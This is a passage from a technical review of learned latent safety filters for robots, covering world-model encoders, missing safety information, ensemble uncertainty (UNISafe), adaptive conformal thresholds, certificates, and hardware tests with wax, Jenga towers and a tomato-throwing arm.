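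The filters prevented collisions but did not keep the robot at least 1 m from the bin's centre, the limit they were meant to enforce. Even with the best filter, the robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 m. In one run that Li plots, the goal was 2 m ahead with the bin in between, so a filter that strictly enforced the limit could hardly have let the robot reach the goal. The limit worked as a buffer, which allowed the filter to make errors without causing a collision.

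### Other robot tests in 2026

Several other hardware tests concern failures that cannot be measured as distance to an obstacle. Cao and Bansal had a robot arm use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and counted a tomato that landed anywhere else as a failure. They trained the world model and the classifier on 350 successful throws and 150 failed ones. They then replayed recorded actions instead of running a task policy, and let four filters intervene, including the latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues.

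The replays included both failed and successful throws, so the test could show rescues as well as needless interference. The comparison was fair because every filter received the same proposed actions. But recorded actions cannot adapt after an override, so the test provides little evidence about whether a robot could resume its task. When the recordings resembled the training data, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. Most of the 480 runs involved conditions that the world model had not learned. The sweeping task in *AnySafe* (2025) also defines failure by where objects end up, in that case on a table.

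The largest sample comes from a robot hand that must turn objects to a requested position without dropping them. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) covers 4,800 goals and more than 13 hours of operation. The filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals when the task policy used the object's state, and from 88 to 46 when it used depth images.

If the filter made no difference, each of the 20 drops with the first policy would be equally likely to occur with or without it, and a split as uneven as 16 to 4 would arise about 1% of the time. Chance is a far less plausible explanation for the second policy's results, although consecutive goals in the same run are not fully independent. The test had enough attempts to detect an improvement even for a policy that dropped an object only once in 75 goals, which would not have been possible with fifteen runs.

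The remaining risk depends heavily on the task policy. Even with the filter, the depth-based policy dropped objects almost three times as often as the state-based policy did without one.

*WAtcher* (2026) tests a guard that looks ahead before an arm acts. Two of its three scenarios, a bottle in the arm's path and an approach that is too low, are essentially collision hazards. In the third, a cup stands near the edge of the table. Over 60 layouts, the guard reduced hazards from 43 to 6 and increased completed tasks from 18 to 44. It gave false alarms in 3 of 60 harmless layouts.

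A version of the guard that did not predict the future allowed 13 hazards. The full guard did better by 12 percentage points, but the interval for that difference runs from −2 to 25, so the benefit of prediction is uncertain, although the guard as a whole clearly helps. For the cup alone, hazards fell from 15 to 3 in 20 layouts.

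## When the latent state leaves out what safety depends on

A photograph of the braking car shows its distance from the wall but not its speed. At 5 m from the wall, the car is safe at 4 m/s and unsafe at 6 m/s, but the picture is the same, so a filter that receives only this picture cannot determine whether the car is safe, whatever network processes it. A second picture taken a tenth of a second later would reveal the speed, because the slower car would have moved 40 cm and the faster one 60 cm. The encoder could still discard this difference if nothing in its training depended on it.

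If the sensors don't capture information that safety depends on, the robot needs another sensor or a memory of earlier observations. If the sensors capture it but the encoder discards it, a different encoder can recover it from the same images.

### Why the filter must make a mistake

Suppose an encoder gives the same latent state to two cars 5 m from the wall, one moving at 4 m/s and the other at 4.4 m/s. In both cases the task policy outputs the same action, which is to hold speed for a tenth of a second. This is safe for the slower car, since V falls from 1 to 0.6. For the faster car, V falls from 0.16 to −0.28, so it can no longer stop in time. The filter's output depends only on the latent state and the proposed action, which are the same for both cars, so it must either allow both actions and let the faster car crash, or block both and stop the slower car needlessly.

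The same holds for any decision rule that uses only these two inputs, including a value function, a classifier or a check on the world model's errors. Mootz and colleagues demonstrate this with their 600 pairs of maze scenes, where the same push is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model's latent state refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was wrong once in every pair. A different threshold would change how many errors are needless refusals and how many are accepted hazards, but there would still be 600 errors in total.

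The block is visible in the camera images, so the encoder lost this information. The latent states of a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes.

The world model's training probably explains this. Its encoder and predictor train together to predict the next latent state, and an encoder that turned every image into the same vector would make that prediction perfect. Mootz and colleagues therefore also use a training objective from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026), in which another network has to reconstruct a sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. This favours information about whatever the actions change, such as the ball's position. The block never moves, and the network can usually reconstruct the actions from the ball's motion alone, so neither objective does much to make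 the encoder keep information about the block.

### A pan of wax and a colour camera

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the first version of the study with the bottle of rice, examines information that the sensors miss. It uses overheating as the failure because an infrared camera shows it well and a colour camera shows it poorly.

In one simulation, a vehicle can drive onto a round hot plate and fails if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its brightness in infrared images always shows its heat, but colour images show a burn only after it has left the plate. The vehicle started on the plate, cool and at rest. A safety policy trained with both kinds of image accelerated off the plate, while one trained with only colour images stayed and overheated. Staying appeared safest in the colour images because no image of a vehicle on the plate looks like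 a failure, whereas leaving may reveal a burn.

The physical test used a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The researchers recorded 180 trajectories by remote control and labelled the failures automatically from the infrared images. The task policy held the pan in place, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

The colour-only filter left the pan on the heat in 17 of 20 trials, even though it usually intervened in time. The wax's infrared brightness averaged 0.59 when the filter intervened, below the failure limit of 0.75, but the safety policy then took the wrong action. In one recorded example, the world model correctly predicted how the rising pan would look, but the classifier labelled the predicted scene a failure. Training on such predictions teaches the safety policy not to lift the pan.

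### Measuring how much an image reveals

To find such gaps before a robot runs, Kim and colleagues estimate the *mutual information* between an image X and its safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label before anyone sees the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing their difference by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes. This share ranges from 0, when the image gives no information about the label, to 1, when it fully determines the label.

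The researchers freeze the world model's image encoder, train a simple linear classifier on its output, and compare the predicted probabilities with the labels of new recordings. For the wax, they obtained:

| Images | Share of uncertainty removed | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22% | 87% |
| Infrared | 80% | 97% |
| Both | 85% | 98% |

If one image in ten shows a failure, the accuracy of 87% is lower than that of a classifier that always answers "safe", which is right 90% of the time but provides no information.

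The estimates for the wax come from only four test recordings. They are also lower bounds, because a better classifier might extract more information from the same encoder. A low estimate therefore does not show whether the camera did not capture the information, the encoder discarded it, or the linear classifier failed to find it.

A world model with memory might make up for a poor image by combining several images. After five time steps, the colour-only model's latent state gave an F1 score of 0.92 for the wax, compared with 0.999 for the model with both cameras. But about 90% of the test states were safe, so labelling every state safe would have scored 0.95. The colour-only model's safety policy failed in most trials, which would have been hard to predict from its F1 score.

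### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

The remedy uses the infrared camera during training but not when the robot is running. The encoder receives colour images, but the world model must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from the latent state. To do this, it has to learn how the wax heats up over the plate and cools when the arm lifts it.

A filter trained this way lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images were no more informative than before, with normalized mutual information still only 0.15. The improvement came from what the model had learned about changes over time, and its F1 score for predictions 16 steps ahead rose from 0.90 to 0.94.

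The filter still could not determine how hot the wax was. It intervened at widely varying temperatures, often well before the limit, whereas the filter with an infrared camera intervened just below the limit. The model had learned in training that lifting the pan cools the wax, so the filter could choose the right action but could not time it accurately. A robot that has to melt the wax without overheating it would need a better sensor.

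A camera can show that rice has spilled from the opaque bottle, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any. Kim and colleagues call this a *prediction gap*, and they call the wax's hidden temperature an *estimation gap*. For the bottle, the robot used its touch sensor while running as well as in training.

### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

Mutual information measures how much information about safety an encoder's output contains, but not how many safe actions a filter will refuse because information is missing. Mootz and colleagues estimate those refusals from recorded actions, each labelled as safe or as a hazard. Two recordings almost never have the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

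Suppose 100 safe actions and 10 hazards fall into four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |
| D | 20 | 0 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 10)/100, or 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must not accept any of these hazards has to refuse both cells, and with them 40% of the safe actions. It doesn't need to refuse any more, because refusing B and C already stops every hazard. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse on the recorded data.

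If the filter is allowed to accept one of the ten hazards, it can accept everything in cell B and refuse only the ten safe actions in C. A calibrated filter, which is allowed to accept a small share of hazards, can therefore refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. It can also use differences within a cell, because its classifier receives the latent state itself.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Whatever the encoder, it would be 100% if one cell covered everything and zero if every recording had its own cell. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but its absolute value means little.

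### A separate encoder for safety

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare the three designs they tested on the scene pairs: a classifier on the planner's unchanged latent state, a world model trained with the safety labels, and a separate safety encoder. In the third design, the planner still uses the original latent state and only the filter uses the safety encoder's latent state.

They divided each latent space into 100 groups and the actions into nine, and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

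| | Planner's latent state | Safety labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped without contact or goal | 61% | 68% | 22% |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap with 50 or 200 groups. Its filter refused fewer safe actions than the other two, except when the filters were allowed to accept 20% of hazards, where all three refused about 4%.

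The goal-reaching rates include only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. In these episodes, the planner reached 72% of goals both without a filter and with the filter that used the separate encoder, so that filter prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters often braked until the episode ran out of time.

This also helps explain their low number of wall contacts, since a stopped ball cannot hit the wall. A fairer comparison is a filter that received the true positions of the ball and the block. It stopped the ball as often as the filter with the separate encoder, and 3% of its episodes ended in wall contact. In 150 episodes, the difference between 3% and 6% is about four contacts, so it may be due to chance.

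The refusal rates depend on more than the information in the latent state. The filter with the true positions refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder, even though it had all the information it needed. Its small classifier had to learn the maze's geometry from coordinates, while the separate encoder had already learned features suited to predicting hazards. The separate encoder also used a different type of network and a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training labels. All the results come from one maze with one type of world model.

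A separate encoder would have helped with the block, but not with wax whose colour is the same at safe and unsafe temperatures, because an encoder cannot recover information the camera never recorded.

### Filters built on pretrained vision models

Engineers can also build a filter on a pretrained image network such as DINOv2. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and Sibai, 2024) used four such networks without changing their weights. On recordings of simulated car accidents, the filters were competitive with ones given the vehicles' true positions.

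Pretrained networks left unchanged do less well in tests where the filter controls the robot. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined five pretrained networks with Hamilton-Jacobi value functions and ran each filter for 50 episodes on each of three simulated tasks. On the Dubins car, the task policy alone spent an average of 8.2 time steps per episode in a failure state. With four of the five unchanged networks, the filtered car spent slightly more time in failure than the car with no filter.

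*Fine-tuning*, which lets value-function training also adjust the image network, reduced failures in 16 of 18 comparisons. These included an image network trained with the world model. The best pretrained network for the Dubins car was a version of DINOv2 that summarizes each image in a single short vector. Fine-tuning reduced its failures from 5.0 to 0.6 time steps per episode.

Fine-tuning can also make a filter too cautious. In a task where a car drives to a goal among hazards, fine-tuning the same network reduced the time the car spent in failure states from 49 time steps to 31, but it also reduced the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal from 44% to 26%. Without a filter, the car always reached the goal but spent 61 time steps in failure states.

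A fine-tuned encoder no longer matches the world model, which learned to predict the old features. Tabbara and colleagues therefore let the critic evaluate each proposed action directly, without predicting the next latent state. This approach resembles the separate safety encoder in the maze, and it avoids retraining the world model. It works only if the current observation contains enough information. In these tests, the robot's own sensors supplied speeds that a single image does not show.

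A good failure classifier did not guarantee a good filter here either. The version of DINOv2 that keeps a description of every image patch gave some of the best classifiers, but after fine-tuning it did not produce the safest filter on any task. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that the size of its representation, roughly 75,000 numbers, makes the value function harder to learn.

### From a safe latent state to a safe robot

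The experiments measure how often filters fail, whereas a *certificate* is meant to prove that they cannot. The certificate here is a function of the latent state that never exceeds the true safety margin of any state the robot can reach, so the robot is safe wherever the function is non-negative. The proof has to allow for errors in predicting the latent state and for different robot states that share the same latent state.

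Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate the allowance for wrong predictions. They start with a barrier function B on the latent space and a controller that lets B fall no faster than a permitted rate c times its current value, according to the world model. Let e be the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, and g the steepest slope of B. The true rate of change can then be lower than predicted by up to g·e:

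dB/dt ≥ −c·B − g·e

If B falls to −g·e/c, the right-hand side is zero, so B cannot fall further. Engineers therefore have to set the barrier's zero level at least g·e/c inside the safe region.

In the example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, but the latent state has only three, which give the vehicles' relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. Unmodelled motion changes the relative position at up to 1 unit per second. With g = 1 and c = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller aims for a distance of 5. In simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other, even though the disturbance always pushed them together.

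The encoder in this example keeps the information that safety depends on, because the relative position determines the distance. In general, an encoder may map both safe and unsafe robot states to the same latent state. Lutkus and colleagues exclude every such latent state from the region their barrier may certify. This is sound, but if every latent state corresponds to at least one unsafe robot state, the barrier cannot certify any of them.

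Sensor noise creates a related problem, because the robot may be in any of several states close to the measured one. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, encode the whole range of possible states and use the lowest barrier value among the resulting latent states. In simulation, a drone carrying a hanging load through a gate avoided collisions in all five flights with this method, compared with one of five when the filter checked only the measured state. The prediction error was still too large for a formal guarantee about the drone. Better sensors would narrow the range of possible states, but they would not separate states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

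Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculate the second margin. For each latent state, they choose one robot state as a reference and find how far the true safety margin can fall below the reference value among all reachable states with that latent state. They call the largest drop the *fiber defect*, D. If the barrier never overstates the safety of the reference states, then

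true safety margin ≥ B − D ≥ −(g·e/c + D)

The lower bound is negative, so engineers have to build both margins into the barrier and check that the robot's actions can still enforce it.

One of their examples behaves like an object that warms at a steady rate and loses heat in proportion to its temperature. The latent state contains only the object's fixed position, so the barrier is always 0.5. The true safety margin is 0.5 minus half the hidden temperature, which starts no higher than 0.8. If the cooling rate is 0.8, the temperature never exceeds 0.8, D is 0.4 and the true margin stays at or above 0.1. If the cooling rate is 0.4, the temperature approaches 1.25 and the true margin falls to about −0.13, even though the barrier is still 0.5 and the world model still predicts the latent state perfectly.

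If the hidden quantity grows without limit and safety keeps falling with it, no margin is large enough. A safe run and a failing run can then produce the same latent states and actions, so no monitor that uses only these can detect the failure, even if it records the whole run. A certificate may still be possible if the hidden quantity can reduce safety only by a limited amount. If the hidden quantity affects how the latent state moves, past latent states may also reveal it. For linear systems, the paper gives engineers a test to apply before training a controller. Under some additional conditions, a certificate with a finite margin is possible only if safety does not depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself.

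The paper also estimates both margins for learned encoders. The system is a cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. Each encoder compresses four numbers into two. Half of the 60 encoders were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. Their average prediction error was slightly higher than that of the others, but their median fiber defect was 0.03 instead of 0.80, or about 6 cm of cart position instead of 1.6 m. With the permitted rate set to 4, the estimated margins allowed for a certificate in 29 of these 30 encoders, but in none of the 29 ordinary encoders that the researchers could evaluate.

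Engineers can measure the prediction error without knowing the true state, but it thus did not indicate which encoders could support a certificate. All 59 encoders in this comparison still kept the cart on the track, so a missing certificate did not mean that the controller failed. The margins were estimates from sampled runs, and the encoders received the cart's true state instead of images.

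## When the world model predicts wrongly

Even if the latent state contains everything safety depends on, a filter can fail because the world model predicts the wrong consequence of an action. Nakamura and colleagues looked for such failures by changing the bag their robot arm handled. They had trained the filter on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. In each test, the bag started in the same position, the arm replayed recorded movements known to spill the sweets, and the filter could intervene.

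The filter intervened much as it did with the red bag when the Skittles bag was green or purple, or when a black cloth covered the table, and nothing spilled. The researchers then tried M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery and hold sweets of different weights. Sweets fell out of both the Classic and the Peanut bags. The filter began to override the movement before the Classic bag spilled, but it did not prevent the spill.

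The researchers suspect that the filter worked on the other Skittles bags because the pretrained image network represents similar bags in similar ways. They think the M&M's spilled because the transition model, which was trained on only one kind of bag, could not predict how a stiffer one moves. The test replayed a single recording, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

### Too cautious or too confident

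A wrong prediction can make V too low or too high. It is too low if the model lacks an action that would save the robot, as in the experiment where the Dubins car's recordings contained no right turns. Suppose the centre of the obstacle lies 0.25 m to the left of the car's line of travel. The car can avoid the obstacle by turning right as late as 0.77 m before it draws level with the centre, but a left turn has to start at least 1.18 m before that point because the car must cross in front of the obstacle. A filter whose model includes only left turns therefore labels the 41 cm in between as unsafe, although the car could still avoid the obstacle there by turning right.

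V is too high if the model cannot represent a bad outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example with a car that has to stay out of two regions. The training recordings never show the car inside one of them, so when the world model predicts a drive into that region, the imagined car jumps to a familiar, safe position elsewhere. The recursion then treats driving into the region as a way to reach safety.

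### Treating disagreement as failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy propose UNISafe, a method that treats unreliable predictions as failures. They train an *ensemble* of five or ten networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Their predictions usually agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little.

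Each network predicts an average and a spread, so UNISafe can distinguish a random outcome from an unfamiliar one. If an oily spatula makes an egg slide unpredictably, all the networks can agree on a wide spread. UNISafe measures only how far their predictions differ beyond this spread. For two networks that predict a single number with the same spread, the measure is

u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−Δ²/4))

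where Δ is the distance between their averages, in units of the spread. It is 0 if the averages coincide, however wide the spread, 0.12 if they are one spread apart and 0.59 if they are three apart.

The new margin function combines this measure with the failure classifier:

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) }

Here ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scale factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a state that looks harmless (ℓ = 0.8) gets a margin of −0.09 if u is 0.59. The recursion then works backwards from such states as it does from spills. The robot therefore avoids situations from which every path leads to failure or to an unfamiliar state, whereas a simple alarm would go off only once the robot got there.

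The researchers set ε using held-out recordings, 100 of them for the block task described below. For each recording, they found the level that disagreement stays below on 95% of steps, then chose ε to be at least as high as this level for 95% of the recordings. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed hazards, because nobody has examples of unknown hazards.

In a car experiment whose recordings contained no failures, the filter with the calibrated threshold correctly labeled 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. With ε raised by 0.3, it correctly labeled only 43% of the unsafe states.

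The benefit depends on what the recordings lack. In another test, a car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 recordings by an expert who never entered the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random drives. The table gives each filter's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that it labels correctly.

| Random drives added | Ordinary latent filter | UNISafe |
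|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no random drives, the ordinary filter did no better than guessing. With 500 or more, the ensemble brought no further improvement.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The researchers tried two task policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. They also changed the blocks' size, weight and friction.

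| Task policy and blocks | Failures: no filter | Failures: ordinary filter | Failures: UNISafe | Unfinished: no filter | Unfinished: UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, usual blocks | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning, changed blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation, usual blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| Imitation, changed blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

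With the imitation policy, the ordinary filter made failures more frequent. This can happen if the filter's safety policy relies on actions whose consequences the world model predicts too favourably. UNISafe reduced failures in all four cases but left more runs unfinished. Separating randomness from unfamiliarity limited the number of unfinished runs. For the first policy with the usual blocks, a version of UNISafe without this separation failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished, compared with 8% unfinished for the full version.

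On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had each made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because every sequence was dangerous, the test could not measure how often either filter intervened unnecessarily.

Avoiding everything unfamiliar can prevent a safe escape. In the car experiments, driving out of the recorded area was a good way to avoid the obstacle, but UNISafe would have counted it as a failure. The researchers had to use the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside that area.

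They also added a rule that the robot halts and waits for a person when the networks disagree even about the safety policy's action. That is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but a car moving at speed cannot simply halt.

### An ensemble can agree and be wrong

Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on a slippery road. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a Dubins car, then added a zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. For the car in the grid example, which turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, this would increase the turning radius from 0.8 to 1.2 m. The car would then have to start turning 1.20 m from the centre of the obstacle instead of 1.02 m. A filter that assumes the old speed would label the 18 cm in between as safe.

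In the run that Cao and Bansal plot, the ensemble's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit the obstacle. A map of the disagreement over the whole area shows no difference between the inside and outside of the zone. Disagreement is high where the recordings don't determine the next state. Here every recording contained the same speed, so all the networks learned that speed and made the same mistake.

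*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in the recurrent world models that many latent filters use. Ensemble disagreement reflected uncertainty about single steps but not the error that builds up over a long imagined rollout. The rollouts drifted towards well-recorded regions of the latent space, where disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from reality. This resembles the car that jumps to a safe position. Every imagined scene after the jump looks ordinary, so only a check on the jump itself can detect the error. UNISafe checks each transition. In the experiment without recorded failures, a method that checked only the resulting latent state recognized just 56% of the unsafe states.

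In some models, ensemble disagreement is almost useless for detecting hazards. For the driving model in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, it scored 0.52 at detecting obstacles, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding more networks would not help if they all learned from data missing the same situations.

### Adapting the threshold while the robot runs

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) argues that UNISafe can keep a robot out of unfamiliar but harmless regions. Its method, ACoFi, leaves the value function unchanged and adjusts the filter's threshold based on how accurate the critic's recent estimates were.

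After the robot acts, ACoFi checks whether the critic overestimated the action's value. It encodes the new observation and computes the value that the training recursion would now assign to that action. If the critic gave the action a value of 3.0 and the new value is only 1.4, ACoFi records an error of 1.6. If the new value is higher than the old one, the error is zero, since only overestimates endanger the robot.

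The filter then needs an allowance for the next error. A threshold calibrated once before deployment would assume that new errors resemble old ones. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead corrects the allowance after every step. The engineer chooses a target miss rate α, where a miss is an error larger than the allowance, and a step size λ. The working rate α_t starts at α and changes by

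α_next = α_t + λ · (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. The allowance is roughly the value that a share 1 − α_t of all past errors stay below. Both Huriot and colleagues, in their car experiment, and Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05.

Take a robot that has recorded 20 errors, with α_t at 0.2. The rule multiplies 21 by 0.8 and rounds up to 17, so the allowance is the 17th smallest error. Say this is 1.0 and the three larger ones are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. The next error is 1.6, which is a miss, so

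α_next = 0.2 + 0.05 · (0.2 − 1) = 0.16

There are now 21 errors, and 22 × 0.84 rounds up to 19. The 19th smallest error is 1.2, so the allowance grows from 1.0 to 1.2. If the new error had been 0.6, α would have risen to 0.21 and the allowance would have stayed at 1.0.

ACoFi subtracts the allowance from the critic's value for each proposed action. If the safety threshold is 0.1 and we ignore a small correction for discounting, an action with a value of 1.25 would pass before this update but not after it.

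Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed varied randomly between zero and twice its usual value, and whose steering also varied. Each run lasted about 600 steps. The value function fell below the threshold on 17.8 steps per run without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. When only the steering varied, the numbers were 19.9, 4.8 and 1.7.

In a harder driving task with movable obstacles, V was negative on 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. The car averaged 5.9 goals per run without a filter but about one with either filter.

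Both experiments counted steps on which the learned value function V was too low. They show that ACoFi keeps V higher, but they do not directly measure collisions. If V is wrong, a high value does not mean the car is safe. On Cao and Bansal's slippery road, ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the fast zone, and the car crashed. The critic had learned from the wrong world model, and its estimates for successive states agreed with each other even though the car was moving faster than the model predicted.

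### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's error directly at each step. The model predicts the next latent state, and when the new camera images arrive, the filter encodes them and calculates the distance between the predicted and observed latent states. Adaptive conformal inference turns these distances into a radius. The filter looks for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction and uses this pessimistic value to decide whether to allow the action.

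For example, suppose V is 0.48 at the predicted latent state and falls by 0.25 per unit of distance in the least safe direction. A radius of 1.0 gives a pessimistic value of 0.23, and a radius of 1.2 gives 0.18. If the threshold is 0.2, the single miss in the earlier example is enough to make the filter refuse the action. In practice, V is a neural network whose slope varies, so the program takes repeated steps in the direction that lowers V and returns to the edge of the region whenever a step goes outside it.

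On the slippery road, the measured error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the fast zone. The pessimistic value fell, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

The search has to stay near the prediction, because most latent vectors do not correspond to any real scene and V is unreliable for them. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the search radius, using prediction errors from held-out recordings. Until the robot has collected enough errors of its own, the filter uses the maximum radius and so starts out cautious.

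Seo and Bajcsy point out that distance in a latent space can be misleading even close to a prediction. In their example, a car's steering may reverse. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because there is no steering to reverse, but a search over latent states near the prediction can find one in which the car has turned towards the obstacle. The filter then blocks a safe action.

### What the coverage theorem bounds

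Adaptive conformal inference comes with a theorem about how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings above, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each other step raises it by 0.01. If α_t reaches zero, the radius becomes infinite, so there can be no miss until α_t rises again. At the other end, an α_t of 1 or more leaves no radius at all, so every step is a miss and α_t falls. It therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05. Adding up all the changes over T steps gives

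share of misses − 0.2 = (0.2 − final α_t) / (0.05 · T)

The difference is at most 0.85/(0.05 · T), or 17/T, which is the theorem's bound. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit of 4.8/T on excess misses, so no run of 100 steps can have more than 24 misses. The argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so it also holds if the road turns slippery halfway through. But the guarantee comes partly from infinite radii, which would make the filter refuse almost everything.

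Capping the radius weakens the result. Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. Over T steps, that share is at most 30% plus 17/T in their simulation, with a probability of at least 95%. For their hardware settings, it is at most 45% plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 75%. In a 100-step run with the hardware settings, the error could thus exceed the radius 62 times without contradicting the theorem.

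The capped version also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true when conditions have changed. Cao and Bansal add that the filter's own recovery actions can break this assumption if the calibration runs include no such actions.

None of these bounds limits the probability of failure. As Mootz and colleagues note, adaptive conformal inference controls the average miss rate over the long run, so the misses may all fall in the second when the bag spills.

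A step can be dangerous even without a miss. The theorem concerns the distance between two latent states, but the decision also depends on V, which the program learned from the same faulty world model. If V is too high everywhere within the radius, its lowest value there is also too high. And if the encoder discards a hazard, such as the block in the maze, the predicted and observed latent states can match perfectly while the robot heads for that hazard.

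### Tests on two robot arms

In Cao and Bansal's simulation, a robot arm has to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Under ordinary conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and completed tasks at a similar rate. In one example, the ordinary latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new one pulled the arm back in time for it to finish the task.

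The researchers then disturbed the model, either by changing its time step or by giving it camera images that were two or four steps old. The new filter completed the most tasks. UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled the arm because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, since the task policy had not learned to resume after an override.

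The hardware test with the dustpan and the tomato used 20 failed and 20 successful recordings per filter in each of three conditions. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato out of the pan, the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. UNISafe classified the jerk as unfamiliar.

When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the new filter rescued about twice as many throws as the next best method. Old images look normal, which probably explains why UNISafe's ensemble did not detect the delay. Comparing the prediction directly with the image does detect it, because the prediction accounts for the arm's latest action and the old image does not yet show its effect.

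The new filter took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others, but this was still within the 67 ms available.

### Whether the error appears in time

A filter that compares predictions with observations can detect an error only after the robot has acted. Detection comes in time only if the error becomes visible long enough before failure is unavoidable.

In the slippery road example, suppose the fast zone surrounds the obstacle and the car from the grid example drives straight at the centre. At the higher speed, the car needs 1.20 m to turn away. If the zone begins 1.10 m from the centre, the car is already in the unsafe set when it enters, and no reaction can save it. Each step of 0.05 s in the zone covers 7.5 cm. If one surprising step is enough to trigger the filter, the zone has to begin at least 1.28 m from the centre for the car to turn away in time. If the filter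 needs five misses in a row, which bring α_t from 0.2 to zero and the radius to its cap, the zone has to begin at least 1.58 m away.

A long stretch of accurate predictions shrinks the radius, which leaves the filter least cautious just before a sudden change. Prediction error is also an imperfect sign of danger. In the dustpan test, the error jumped when the tomato bounced harmlessly as the arm grasped the pan.

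The hardware results are evidence that feedback can arrive in time, even for a sudden jerk. It may still arrive too late for the M&M's bag, whose stiffness may show only once the arm begins to lift it. Even an early override helps only if the safety policy still works in the new conditions, and that policy learned from the same world model. Cao and Bansal call their method reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee.

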